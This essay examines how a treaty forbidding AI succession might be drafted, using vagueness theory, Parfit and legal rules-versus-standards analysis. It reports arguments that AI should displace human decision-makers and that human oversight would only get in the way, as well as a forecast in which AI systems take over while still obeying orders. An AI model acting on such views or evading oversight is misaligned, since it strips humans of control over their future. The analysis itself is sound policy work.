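# Bright lines or case-by-case judgement in a moratorium on AI succession

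## What a moratorium on AI succession would forbid

AI succession means that AI systems replace humanity as the beings who decide the future, whether or not humans die out. A succession moratorium would be a binding agreement to take no irreversible step toward that outcome until people have made a considered decision about it. No such agreement exists. A succession moratorium would be narrower than a general pause on AI development, because companies could still build models and offices could still use them, as long as nobody gave AI systems power that humans could not take back. Some would argue that building a strong enough model already does that.

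### The forms succession could take

In the most obvious form of AI succession, humans die out and AI systems replace them. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "AI successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world even if that meant human extinction.

Humans could also survive and lose the power to decide. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's views and not the company's, traces this to ordinary competition. In its example, a firm's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than people could even with AI to help them. Human managers only slow the firm down, so the owners have a strong incentive to stop managing. If the same thing happens across the economy, markets may end up serving the demands of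 machines as much as those of people, or more. This could happen without anyone wanting succession, and even while humans still sign the decisions. AI may in fact be making those decisions, which is a decision-handoff, or it may only have become able to overpower humans if it chose to, which is a trust-handoff.

AI succession could also happen through law. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), suggests giving AI systems basic economic and political rights. Digital minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, but warns readers not to take the number too literally. Far fewer would be enough, since eight billion and one AI citizens with one vote each would outnumber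 eight billion human voters. Adelstein considers the proposal part of the liberal tradition, because it extends rights to beings whose welfare counts morally. The timing is awkward for anyone drafting a moratorium, because a parliament would pass the law while AI citizens were few, and humans would lose their majority years later without making any further decision.

A moratorium on AI succession would also have to state whether a person whose mind runs largely on a machine still counts as one of the humans it protects. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that talk of successionists hides a larger group in Silicon Valley, who reject replacement by AI but want "posthumans" to take over from the biological species. These posthumans would be transformed versions of existing people, who had merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. In *The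 "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Torres quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as wanting tools that "augment and elevate people" and not entities that replace them. Merging makes that distinction hard to maintain, because at some degree of augmentation the tool does most of the thinking.

### The long reflection

Much of the case for waiting comes from the long reflection, an idea in moral philosophy. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill set it out in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), and Toby Ord took it up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020). The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre founded at Oxford, described it in its research agenda as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value. The institute gave spreading to the stars as an example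 of a decision that might have to wait for the outcome. It left open whether such a period is warranted and how anyone would run it.

MacAskill starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery. People today probably hold some belief that their descendants will find just as appalling, and they can't tell which one. So humanity should first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then keep as many options open as it can while it thinks. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview he extends this to a million years. Ten thousand years is one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future, equivalent to about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

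He also considered the shortcut of telling very capable and obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He called that "quite a reckless thing to do", although he is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to find. He would have AI systems supply arguments and let people decide. But he also mentioned an alternative in which decision-making passes gradually from humans to artificial agents over a very long time, so even the best-known advocate of the long reflection leaves room for gradual succession.

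A moratorium follows from the long reflection if people may be badly wrong about what matters, they will understand it better later, a completed succession could not be reversed, and delay does little harm compared with what is at stake. It then makes sense to forbid what cannot be undone and permit the rest. These premises are open to dispute, and the economist Robin Hanson rejects the long reflection altogether. MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that delay is better than acting now only if the decision-makers expect to be better informed later or expect the action to become more beneficial. The benefits of acting may also shrink during the delay, and sometimes the opportunity is lost.

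Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, worries instead that leaving the choice to wise descendants helps mainly in futures where they are in control, and those futures were likely to go well anyway. He thinks bad futures tend to come about when events pass a point of no return that nobody meant to pass. Gloor was writing about priorities among risks to the far future, not about a moratorium. But if he is right, an agreement that bound only people who set out to hand over the world would miss most of the danger. The agreement would also have to cover drift toward succession through small steps that nobody plans as a whole.

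### What makes a step irreversible

For a moratorium, an irreversible step is one after which humans could not take back the power they had given up, even if they later wanted to. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Although nobody can change the fact that an act happened, MichaelA argues that what counts is how far its effects would fade once people stopped sustaining them, and how far people could undo them by trying.

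Some steps toward AI succession are harder to reverse than others. If a city uses an AI system to draft its planning decisions but still employs its planners, the council can cancel the contract and be back where it started within months. If the council dismissed the planners ten years ago, it must first train new ones, perhaps with nobody left who remembers the work. Giving AI systems the vote is harder still to reverse, because repeal may need the consent of the AI voters who would lose by it. Extinction cannot be reversed at all. The drafter of a moratorium therefore has to say how slow or costly a reversal may be before the step counts as irreversible, and any figure will be somewhat arbitrary. A step can also become harder to reverse without any new decision, as when a planning contract that was easy to cancel in its first year is hard to cancel in its tenth.

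Adelstein doubts that irreversibility favours the human side. He argues that one could equally say that leaving power with humans is irreversible and should wait until everyone is sure. Humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he does not find it obvious that human power which may later pass to AI is safer than AI power which may later pass back. This is a fair point against a moratorium with no end, but it is weaker against a temporary one, because humans who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, whereas after a handover they could get it back only if the AI were willing to return it. Adelstein partly concedes this, since he wants any early handover to include a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, through which humans could retake control. Such a process would be worth having only if the AI systems would obey it, and people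 would need to know before the handover that they would.

### Who would hand over, and when

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks succession is coming in any case. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel he gave the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
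2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Richard Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. His argument starts from the premise that there is no global consensus on how the world should be run. A moratorium is an attempt to create one, at least on this question. Sutton is therefore predicting that a moratorium would fail, but his argument gives no reason to think a successful one would be wrong.

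He has separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he sees designed intelligence as the success of that effort and as a major transition in the universe, from things that copy themselves to things that someone designs. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AI systems as offspring or as strangers. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace the change with courage and pride, and he opposes centralised control based on fear. He would presumably see a moratorium as that kind of control. Yet he told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. A drafter could quote that remark in support of a moratorium, since most people have not agreed to succession.

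Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, goes further. In his interview series, which includes *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, he asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. He also organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. People connected with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026), in.gr's Greek summary of the Vox report. According to Sigal Samuel, Faggella argued there that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries its flame. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience that humans cannot imagine, perhaps humans should let it.

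The argument works only if AI systems can have experiences. If they can't, the handover would put out the flame, because no one would be left who could experience anything. Someone could accept everything Faggella says about the torch and still want that question settled before any handover.

Adelstein is also for handing over, but on conditions. He expects AI systems to become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and quick enough for decisions that will come too fast for human deliberation. He does not think human oversight would improve matters once AI is clearly the better judge; he compares it to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Before most critical decisions pass to AI, however, he wants the following:

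- strong evidence that the systems have no hidden hostile motives
- real ability in philosophy, which surveys of professional philosophers could help to check
- willingness to revise their values instead of locking them in
- stable preferences, which he says current systems lack
- intelligence equal to the decisions in question, and far beyond the human level before they take most of them
- a record of good decisions at low stakes, such as running a company, and then a period in which humans make the high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI

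By his own list, it is not yet time for a handover. But he is uneasy about measures to prevent one in the short term, because he thinks they make it less likely that one will ever happen.

Others in the field hold similar views, though how many is hard to tell. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes, and she quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a fully aligned AI choose humanity's direction. She asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that people inside Anthropic believe humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he believed in surrendering human free will to AI, according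 to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.

Jan Kulveit's position is the closest to a moratorium. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) he calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but most of the essay is about why they spread. He argues that people who build AI while believing it may be catastrophic feel a painful tension, and that a story in which AI replacing humans is noble or inevitable relieves it. One commenter objected that Kulveit analysed his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that much the same essay could be written about the AI safety movement. The objection seems right to the extent that explaining why a belief is attractive doesn't show whether it is true.

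In the appendix, which bears more directly on a moratorium, Kulveit allows that some future version of humanity may want a handover. He argues that humans could be much wiser, individually and collectively, and should work on that first. A choice they made after such reflection would be very different from a handover that competition forced on them. He also separates the claim that some succession might one day be desirable from the bolder claim that the succession likely to happen by default would be good, and accuses successionists of defending the first while relying on the second. Adelstein and Kulveit disagree about a great deal, including whether AI systems or humans have to improve first, but neither would support a handover today.

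### A line or a judgement

If governments agreed to a moratorium on AI succession, its drafters would still have to say what it forbids, and succession might not happen all at once. For example, a country with 100 areas of public decision, from bus timetables to the command of the army, could hand them to AI one at a time. We will call this the handover series.

The drafters could set a bright line in advance, meaning a rule whose application depends on a few easily checked facts, such as that no AI system may vote or that no more than 40 of the 100 areas may be transferred. Everyone could see whether the country had kept to the rule, but the number 40 is arbitrary, and the line may well be in the wrong place. Alternatively, the drafters could have a court or commission judge each transfer when it comes up. That body would know far more about each case than the drafters did, but it would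 also face a long run of requests that each look reasonable. *The Silent Consensus* warns that people may reach an outcome they dislike even if they decide wisely at every step.

Adelstein expects clear moments of decision even in a slow handover, because at some point people would have to give AI systems control over the legal system. If so, the drafters of a moratorium can name specific decisions to forbid. But if succession comes through competition between firms and offices, there may be no such moment, and each transfer of control will look much like the one before it.

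## Why gradual succession has no natural boundary

In the handover series, humans govern the country before the first of the 100 transfers but not after the last, so it seems that one of the transfers must have ended human rule. A drafter who could find that transfer would know exactly what to forbid.

The boundary would be easier to find if some areas mattered far more than others. If command of the army passed to AI in a single step, people could reasonably treat that step as the boundary, and Adelstein expects control of the legal system to mark such a moment. But governments can break large transfers into small ones. An army could let AI order fuel, then schedule repairs, then read satellite images and rank targets, and only much later give the order to fire. A court service could let AI schedule hearings, then write first drafts of judgments, then decide small claims. So suppose that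 the 100 areas matter roughly equally and that no single one determines who governs.

### The sorites argument

Philosophers know this kind of series from the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after *soros*, the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one, so it appears that no number of grains makes a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025), the puzzle needs an ordered series of cases in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. The handover series fits this description.

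Let H(n) stand for "humans still govern the country when AI holds n of the 100 areas". The argument then has 101 premises:

- Premise 0: H(0).
- Premise 1: If H(0), then H(1).
- Premise 2: If H(1), then H(2).
- Premises 3 to 99 continue in the same way.
- Premise 100: If H(99), then H(100).
- Conclusion: H(100).

An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. This one uses only modus ponens, the rule that "A" and "if A, then B" together imply "B". Premises 0 and 1 give H(1), which together with premise 2 gives H(2), and after 100 uses of the rule we reach H(100). We can also check validity by working backwards. Suppose H(100) is false and premises 1 to 100 are all true. Then H(99) must be false, because otherwise premise 100 would be false. By the same reasoning H(98) is false, and so on down to H(0), which contradicts premise 0.

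The conclusion is absurd, since it means humans still govern a country in which AI makes every public decision. Premise 0 is plainly true, so anyone who keeps to ordinary logic must reject at least one of the 100 conditionals. Rejecting one means saying that a particular small transfer ended human government, which few people would want to say about any of the transfers.

The argument also runs in reverse. If AI governs when it holds all 100 areas, and taking back one area never changes that, then AI governs even when it holds none. In a political dispute, a ministry that wanted one more transfer could use the original argument, while a campaigner who regarded automated bus timetables as the start of succession could use the reversed one.

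In an informal version of the puzzle that philosophers call the forced march, someone has to classify each case in the series in turn, and each answer seems to commit her to the same answer about the next case. A commission that reviewed transfers one at a time would face the same problem. Once it had ruled that humans still governed after the 36th transfer, it would struggle to explain why they did not after the 37th. This puzzle is about whether a description still applies, whereas the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer is about whether each step is worth taking.

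### Where philosophers think the argument fails

Epistemicists hold that one of the conditionals is false and that nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, maintains that when someone takes a heap of sand apart grain by grain, there is one particular grain whose removal means it is no longer a heap. Likewise, the 57th transfer in the handover series might be the one that ends human government, even though the country looks almost the same the day after as the day before. On Williamson's account, the way people are disposed to use a word fixes its exact boundary, but nobody can know all those dispositions or how they combine.

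He adds that such knowledge requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a margin for error. In a gradual succession, people can know that humans govern after n transfers only if humans would also govern after n + 1. If the 57th transfer is the one that ends human rule, humans still govern after the 56th, but nobody can know this, and anyone who says so is right by luck.

A drafter can't write an unknowable number into a treaty. The margin for error still has a practical use, because a commission that approved a transfer only when it *knew* that humans would govern afterwards would always stop short of the boundary. But the commission might not be able to tell what it knew from what it only believed. Many philosophers also find the hidden boundary hard to accept. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, considers the best defences of it resourceful but dismisses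 them as "merely tours de force".

Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine, think that ordinary usage leaves the boundary undecided. Usage permits some ways of making a vague word precise and rules out others. Suppose, for illustration, that it lets us place the end of human government after any number of transfers from 30 to 70, which gives 41 permissible cut-offs. A sentence is true if it holds on all 41, false if it holds on none, and neither if it holds on only some. So it is true that humans govern after ten transfers, but neither true nor false that they govern after 50.

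This helps explain why the premises are so tempting. The conditional "if H(50), then H(51)" fails only if the cut-off is exactly 50, and holds on the other 40 choices. The same goes for every conditional in the disputed zone, so none of these premises is false, but none is quite true either. Yet the general claim that one more transfer *never* makes a difference is false, because it fails on every choice. Oddly, it is then true that there is a last number of transfers at which humans govern, but not true of any particular number that it is the last. Critics consider this reason enough to reject the view. A treaty drafter may be comfortable with it, because it means that a limit of 40 would settle something that language had left open. A limit of 45 would have been no less correct, though a limit of 95 would be a mistake.

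Others say that truth comes in degrees. On the simplest version, H(0) is completely true, H(100) is completely false, and each transfer lowers the degree of truth by a hundredth, so H(50) is half true. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of complete truth by however much its second part is less true than its first. Each of the 100 conditionals is therefore 0.99 true, but someone who accepts them all loses a hundredth at every step and ends with a completely false conclusion. The argument is still valid if a valid argument need only preserve complete truth. Kenton Machina proposed instead that the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise, and the argument fails that test because 0 is less than 0.99.

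Degrees of truth fit the sense that human government would fade rather than end, but they are harder to turn into a prohibition, because a transfer either goes ahead or it doesn't. Nobody has justified the particular numbers either, such as why H(50) should be 0.5 true and not 0.6. Williamson (2016), in an Aeon essay, objects to fuzzy logic with the example of two heaps that match grain by grain. If "there is a heap on the right" and "there is no heap on the left" are each half true, fuzzy logic makes the combination half true as well, although the heaps do not differ. Similarly, if two countries had each transferred the same 50 areas, a court that found human government intact in one and lost in the other would be half right under fuzzy logic, when it should be simply wrong.

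Diana Raffman's contextualism, published in 1994, starts from how people classify cases. If a commission compares the country after 47 transfers with the country after 48, it will see no relevant difference and will classify them alike. The sorites argument, however, requires each case to be judged by itself. Raffman thinks people accept its conditionals, which say that if one case qualifies then so does the next, because they confuse them with the true claim that neighbouring cases are classified alike when judged as a pair. She also argues that when someone made to judge each case in order finally changes her answer, she becomes disposed to reclassify some of the cases she has just passed. A commission that refused the 48th transfer would probably come to see the 46th and 47th, which it had approved, as mistakes.

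Critics object that Raffman's account describes how people behave when they must judge each step of a series in turn, and doesn't solve the puzzle about the series itself. The objection matters less for a moratorium, because a commission of this sort really would have to judge one transfer after another. Raffman's account suggests that its verdicts would depend on which comparison the treaty required. If the commission always compared a proposed transfer with the last one, it would hardly ever find a reason to refuse. It would do better to compare the result with the country as it was before the first transfer.

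A drafter probably doesn't have to decide which of these philosophers is right about whether the boundary is hidden, undecided or absent, because none of them offers one that a treaty could copy.

### Several dimensions, and no clear edge to the grey zone

The handover series is simpler than any real handover, because it measures everything by one number. LessWrong's *Handoff* (2026), a reference page on the forum, lists seven ways in which a handover to AI can vary:

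- how much damage the AI systems could do if they wanted to
- how closely humans still examine their decisions
- who has handed over, from a single person to humanity as a whole
- which decisions the systems make
- how capable they are
- how easily humans could reverse the arrangement
- who knows about it

Succession has several dimensions, so there may be no answer to which of two countries is closer to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about colour, noting that people may be unable to say which of two reddish patches is redder when they differ in hue and brightness. One country might have transferred 60 areas to AI while keeping officials who read every decision and could take over the work tomorrow. Another might have transferred only 20, with nobody checking the decisions and the old staff long gone. A limit of 40 areas would stop the first country and permit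 the second, which seems the wrong way round. A country that stayed at 40 could also still move toward succession by cutting back its checks.

Even the count of transferred areas is less exact than it looks, because "transferred" is vague too. An official in charge of one area may reject a third of the AI's proposals in her first year, a tenth in her fifth, and none in her tenth. At some point the AI began to run the area, although nobody transferred it.

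The treaty could mark out a grey zone instead of a single line, but somebody would still have to draw the zone's edges. It might permit the first 30 transfers, forbid everything after the 70th, and send those in between to a commission. This design is sensible in some respects, but the sorites argument now applies at 30 and again at 70. Why should the 31st transfer need review if the 30th does not? Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that it is unclear which cases are borderline, as well as what to say about them. Adding more zones does not help, because each zone needs edges of its own. Mark Sainsbury concluded that vague words have no boundaries of any order, and compared falling under such a word to being drawn toward a magnetic pole. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart recognised something similar in statutes, whose general terms have what he called an open texture.

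### When the people themselves change

In the handover series so far, power passes from humans to AI, and both parties stay fixed. If people merge with machines, the party that is supposed to keep its power also changes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit worked out what gradual replacement does to a single person's identity, and much of his argument applies here.

Parfit imagines a range of operations that he calls the Combined Spectrum. In the first case, surgeons do nothing to him. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with different ones, so that he loses some memories, gains a few that fit the life of the film star Greta Garbo, and starts to enjoy acting. Further along, they replace more cells, and the person who wakes up is less like Parfit and more like Garbo in body and mind. In the last case, they destroy his brain and body and use new matter to build a perfect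 replica of Garbo at age 30.

Parfit combined physical and mental change because either change alone would let one say that he survives in every case. If only the matter changed, the resulting person would always have his memories and character. If only the mind changed, the brain would still be his. By the far end of the Combined Spectrum both connections are gone, and the replica of Garbo is clearly someone else. So either there is a sharp borderline somewhere, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death, or in the middle cases there is no answer to whether the resulting person is Parfit.

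Performing the operations would not reveal a borderline. At some point in the range, the person who woke up would for the first time deny being Parfit, but Parfit sees no reason to trust that belief. He concludes that in the middle cases the question is "empty", meaning that someone could know everything about what had happened and still be unable to answer it. He compares these cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. If no rule determines whether it is the same club, there is nothing more to discover. *A Response* (Parfit 1987) adds the case of a stereo system whose owner has replaced about half the parts.

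Parfit's view is much easier to accept about groups than about oneself. Most people feel that if someone will be in agony tomorrow, it must be either true or false that "it will be me". But hardly anyone believes that a nation exists over and above its citizens, its territory and the way they live together, and the same seems true of humanity. Machinery could take over a population's thinking one per cent at a time, while customs and memories changed too, until the last generation had no biological or cultural tie to the people who signed the treaty. There need be no year in which humanity ended. Asking the later generations would not settle the question, since every one of them might sincerely call itself human.

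A drafter who agreed with Parfit would ask about particular facts, such as how much of a person's brain is still biological, instead of trying to define the essence of "humanity". People could measure those facts, but they also come in degrees, so the treaty would still need a numerical cutoff.

### Trust-handoff and decision-handoff

The handover series counts only who makes decisions, so it would miss another way that power can pass to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft he posted for comment in March. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive.

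Kokotajlo compares a decision-handoff, in which AI in fact makes the decisions, to the reign of a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom would invade its neighbour would study the vizier. A small decision-handoff happens when a programmer stops thinking about how her code is organised and accepts whatever the AI suggests. In his example of a large one, set in July 2028 of the scenario, AI systems negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterparts, and the human oversight committee approves it because its earlier objections had always proved mistaken.

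A trust-handoff requires only that AI could do serious harm if it chose to. A programmer makes a small one when she uses code in which the AI could have hidden a security flaw without her noticing. A large one happens in the scenario in September 2027, when thousands of copies of one AI system help secure the company's own network while designing their successor. In one of the two endings the AI systems take over, and Kokotajlo puts the point of no return at around that month. For several months afterwards, chief executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders, and the AI systems keep obeying them.

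This is a problem for a limit on the number of areas. A country that had transferred only the security of its computer networks, one area out of 100, might already depend on the AI's good behaviour in the other 99. Kokotajlo thinks powerful people will probably make this kind of mistake, handing over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, keeping humans in the process when they mostly get in the way. He says he is not confident of this.

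Kokotajlo also says that both kinds of handoff are "spectra rather than binaries", and that he speaks of them as events only to make communication easier. One commenter thought this was the problem. Kokotajlo had written that, ideally, a scheme in which AI systems watch each other might let humanity avoid a trust-handoff forever. He had also written that an extreme form of trust-handoff would be a system in which diverse AI systems monitor each other and could take over only if all of them colluded. The commenter pointed out that these sound like the same arrangement. By the same standard, shareholders would have made a trust-handoff to their company's employees, who could all decide to wreck it, and nobody describes companies that way. The commenter doubted anyone would ever make a decision that felt clearly like "I'm handing off trust now", and preferred to ask how much oversight there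 was, how good the checks were, and how far power was concentrated in one AI system.

Another commenter wondered about a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on AI-written briefings. That also begins to look like a decision-handoff.

The reply to the main objection called the comparison with employees and shareholders a good one, expressed some dissatisfaction with the proposed terms, and asked for alternatives. It said the concepts could be tested, but agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure. It did not address the doubt about whether anyone would recognise the handover when it happened.

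These concepts are useful even though the events they describe have no clear boundaries, just as "bald" is a useful word even though baldness is a matter of degree. It is worth knowing, for example, that a country can lose the power to resist AI before it stops making its own decisions. But a treaty that only banned states from making a "trust-handoff" would be nearly impossible to apply, because every state could sincerely deny having made one. If nobody will recognise the moment of handoff on their own, the treaty has to define it.

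### Drawing a line anyway

Laws often set a precise boundary within a gradual change. Nobody becomes fit to vote overnight, and a sorites argument in steps of one day would show that newborn babies are fit to vote or that nobody is. Countries still set a voting age, which is 18 in most of them and 16 in Austria. That age makes the voting law precise even though the concept of maturity remains vague.

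Such a line is arbitrary only within limits. A voting age of 3 or 60 would be a mistake, but 16 and 18 both seem defensible. Raffman's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, makes a similar point about ordinary language. People can stop calling ballerinas "old" at 33, 32 or 31 and a half without misusing the word. She says these stopping places have no "legislative force", since nobody who stops elsewhere has made an error. A legislature can give one of the permissible stopping places that force, so that people who go past it break a rule even though they haven't misused the word.

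Parfit argues that if people settle an empty question by picking a point on the spectrum, the point has no moral significance of its own, and it would be irrational to regard the case just before it as survival and the case just after it as death. He is right, and a treaty's defenders should admit that the 41st transfer would be hardly worse than the 40th. But they can reply that some transfer has to be the first one refused, and that any other choice would be open to the same complaint. Once a state has agreed to a limit of 40, it also has a new reason to refuse the 41st, because other states are holding back in the expectation that it will do so.

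A badly placed voting age does limited damage, because a mature 17-year-old who cannot vote this year will be able to vote later, but a limit on transfers that was too high might do damage that nobody could repair. This is a reason to set the limit at the cautious end of the permissible range. Suppose the last safe number of transfers is unknown and equally likely to be any number from 30 to 70. Raising the limit from 30 to 31 would then carry a 1 in 41 chance of passing it. The extra transfer would be worth that risk only if its benefit were more than one forty-first of the harm of losing control for good. Supporters of a moratorium think the harm is far more than 41 times the benefit, so on these figures they should stop at 30.

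The calculation assumes a hidden fact, which epistemicists would accept but most other philosophers of vagueness would not. Those philosophers, however, deny only that there is a hidden fact about the meaning of "govern". Whether people could still take an area back depends on staff, machinery and how the AI systems behave. These can fail suddenly even when the words that describe them are vague. In that case there is a fact the drafter doesn't know, and the calculation applies.

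A limit of 30 areas would be hard to apply as well as arbitrary. A voting age is easy to apply because states register births, but there is no record of when an official stopped using her own judgement. To make the limit equally sharp, the treaty would have to define a transfer, for example as any area in which officials had changed fewer than one in 20 of the AI's decisions over the past year. That threshold would also be arbitrary, and a ministry could avoid falling below it by making trivial edits to enough decisions.

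## Rules and standards in legal theory

A ministry can obey the treaty but still defeat its purpose by making trivial edits to stay within a limit. The drafters could prevent this by forbidding any "unreasonable" transfer of power to AI and letting a court decide which transfers qualify, but then no ministry would know beforehand what it could lawfully do. Legal scholars have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly for everyday matters such as speeding, pollution and noise.

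A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because only the driver's speed matters. A law against driving "faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a court has to consider the weather, the traffic and anything else that affects safety. Russell Korobkin (2000) uses these examples to introduce the subject in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) gave an influential economic account of the choice between rules and standards. He distinguishes them by timing, since legislators give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, illustrates this with water pollution. Lawmakers can publish a list of substances that nobody may release, or they can forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a court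 to decide after a spill whether the substance was hazardous.

### What each form costs

Someone has to draft the law, and the people subject to it pay for advice on what it permits. Courts and the parties to a dispute pay for adjudication. There are also losses from error, when people do harmful things the law should have prevented or give up useful things it should have allowed.

Suppose a country lets its councils use AI to decide appeals against parking fines, and wants officials to keep checking the results. A rule would require an official to reread one decision in ten. A standard would require "adequate" checking, and a court would decide what that meant whenever someone complained. Here are some invented figures:

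| Cost | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, paid once | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Advice, per council | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Adjudication, average per council | €1,000 | €8,000 |
| Error, average per council | €8,000 | €2,000 |

The rule costs more to draft because the government must first find out how much rereading is enough. Legal advice costs more under the standard because lawyers have to predict what a court will think. The adjudication figures assume that one council in 50 goes to court under the rule, at €50,000 a case, and one in ten under the standard, at €80,000 a case. Error is higher under the rule because rereading one decision in ten will be too little for some councils and a waste of time for others.

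Once the law exists, each council therefore costs €10,000 under the rule and €20,000 under the standard. For *n* councils the totals are:

- Rule: €2,000,000 + €10,000 × *n*
- Standard: €200,000 + €20,000 × *n*

The rule and the standard cost the same when €10,000 × *n* = €1,800,000, or at 180 councils. With 1,000 councils, the rule would cost €12 million and the standard €20.2 million. This is why Kaplow favours rules for frequent conduct, such as dry cleaners disposing of fluids, and standards for substances that hardly anyone uses.

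The result depends on the cost of error. If the rule suited councils so badly that error cost €18,000 per council instead of €8,000, the standard would be cheaper however many councils there were. Kaplow thinks the standard may well produce more error than the rule. A court might eventually draw fine distinctions under a standard, but these improve behaviour only if people can predict them, and often they can't.

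Succession could happen only once, so let *n* be one. The rule now costs €2,010,000 and the standard €220,000, but the €1.79 million saved by choosing the standard is trivial next to the permanent loss of human control. Kaplow's argument from frequency is strong when drafting costs are a large part of what is at stake, and here they are a tiny part. A hundred times as much drafting would be worth paying for if it reduced the chance of an irreversible mistake even slightly.

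The number may also be more than one. Kaplow points out that conduct can be frequent even when courts rarely hear about it, because people who know a rule mostly comply. A ban on AI voters would apply to every election in every country that signed, and might never lead to a lawsuit. If 50 countries each went through the handover series, there would be 5,000 transfers. But these would vary so much that drafters could learn a lot about bus timetables from the first few countries and still know very little about command of the army. On drafting costs alone, then, rules suit the routine transfers and judgement suits the rare and momentous ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants bright lines mainly for the momentous ones.

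### Timing and detail

Kaplow would distinguish the choice of when to give a law its content from the choice of how detailed to make it. He would say that people confuse the two when they make the common objection that a limit of 40 transfers is crude and conclude that a court should decide instead.

A limit of 40 is a simple rule. A 300-page schedule with separate conditions for each of the 100 areas would also be a rule, though not a bright line, if the drafters finished it before anyone acted. "No unreasonable transfers" is a standard. A court could apply it simply, by checking only whether the old staff could still do the work, or elaborately, by hearing expert evidence on every way in which a handover can vary. So a drafter who finds the limit of 40 too crude can add detail to it without giving any power to a court.

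Kaplow disputes many commentators' assumption that standards are more subtle than rules because a court can consider everything. He argues that this would be true only if courts had almost unlimited time and money. In a modest dispute, the parties will not commission a dozen expert studies, and the judge will not spend a year on the case. Tax codes distinguish far more cases than a jury would if asked what a fair tax was.

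Detail makes a law harder to learn, but this matters less when few people need to learn it. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which roads may carry hazardous loads. Most drivers can safely ignore them, while the firms that regularly carry such loads have good reason to study them. A moratorium would mainly bind governments and large AI companies, which can pay lawyers to read 300 pages. But voters and foreign observers would find it harder to see whether a country was complying, and easy checking is much of the appeal of a bright line.

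Rules and standards can also turn into each other. If one court decides that a flat without heating is not "habitable", and later courts treat that decision as binding, landlords are under a rule about heating. If judges keep excusing drivers who had a good reason to exceed 65 miles per hour, the speed limit gradually becomes a standard. Korobkin therefore treats the two forms as ends of a spectrum. Kaplow regards precedent as a slow way to make a rule, and wonders why lawmakers shouldn't announce the rule earlier. Waiting makes sense if they will learn something in the meantime, but he thinks they would usually learn more from a study than from one case that happens to reach a court. A moratorium is an extreme example of the problem with waiting for cases, since people might learn the most about irreversible transfers from one they could not undo.

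### Where rules miss their purpose

Drafters write a rule before they have seen the cases, so it will usually forbid some harmless things and permit some harmful ones. Lawyers call this over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. Under it, a neighbour can play his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, even if he could easily wear headphones. The limit of 40 transfers has the same weakness, since a country can stay well below it and still give up powers that it can't take back.

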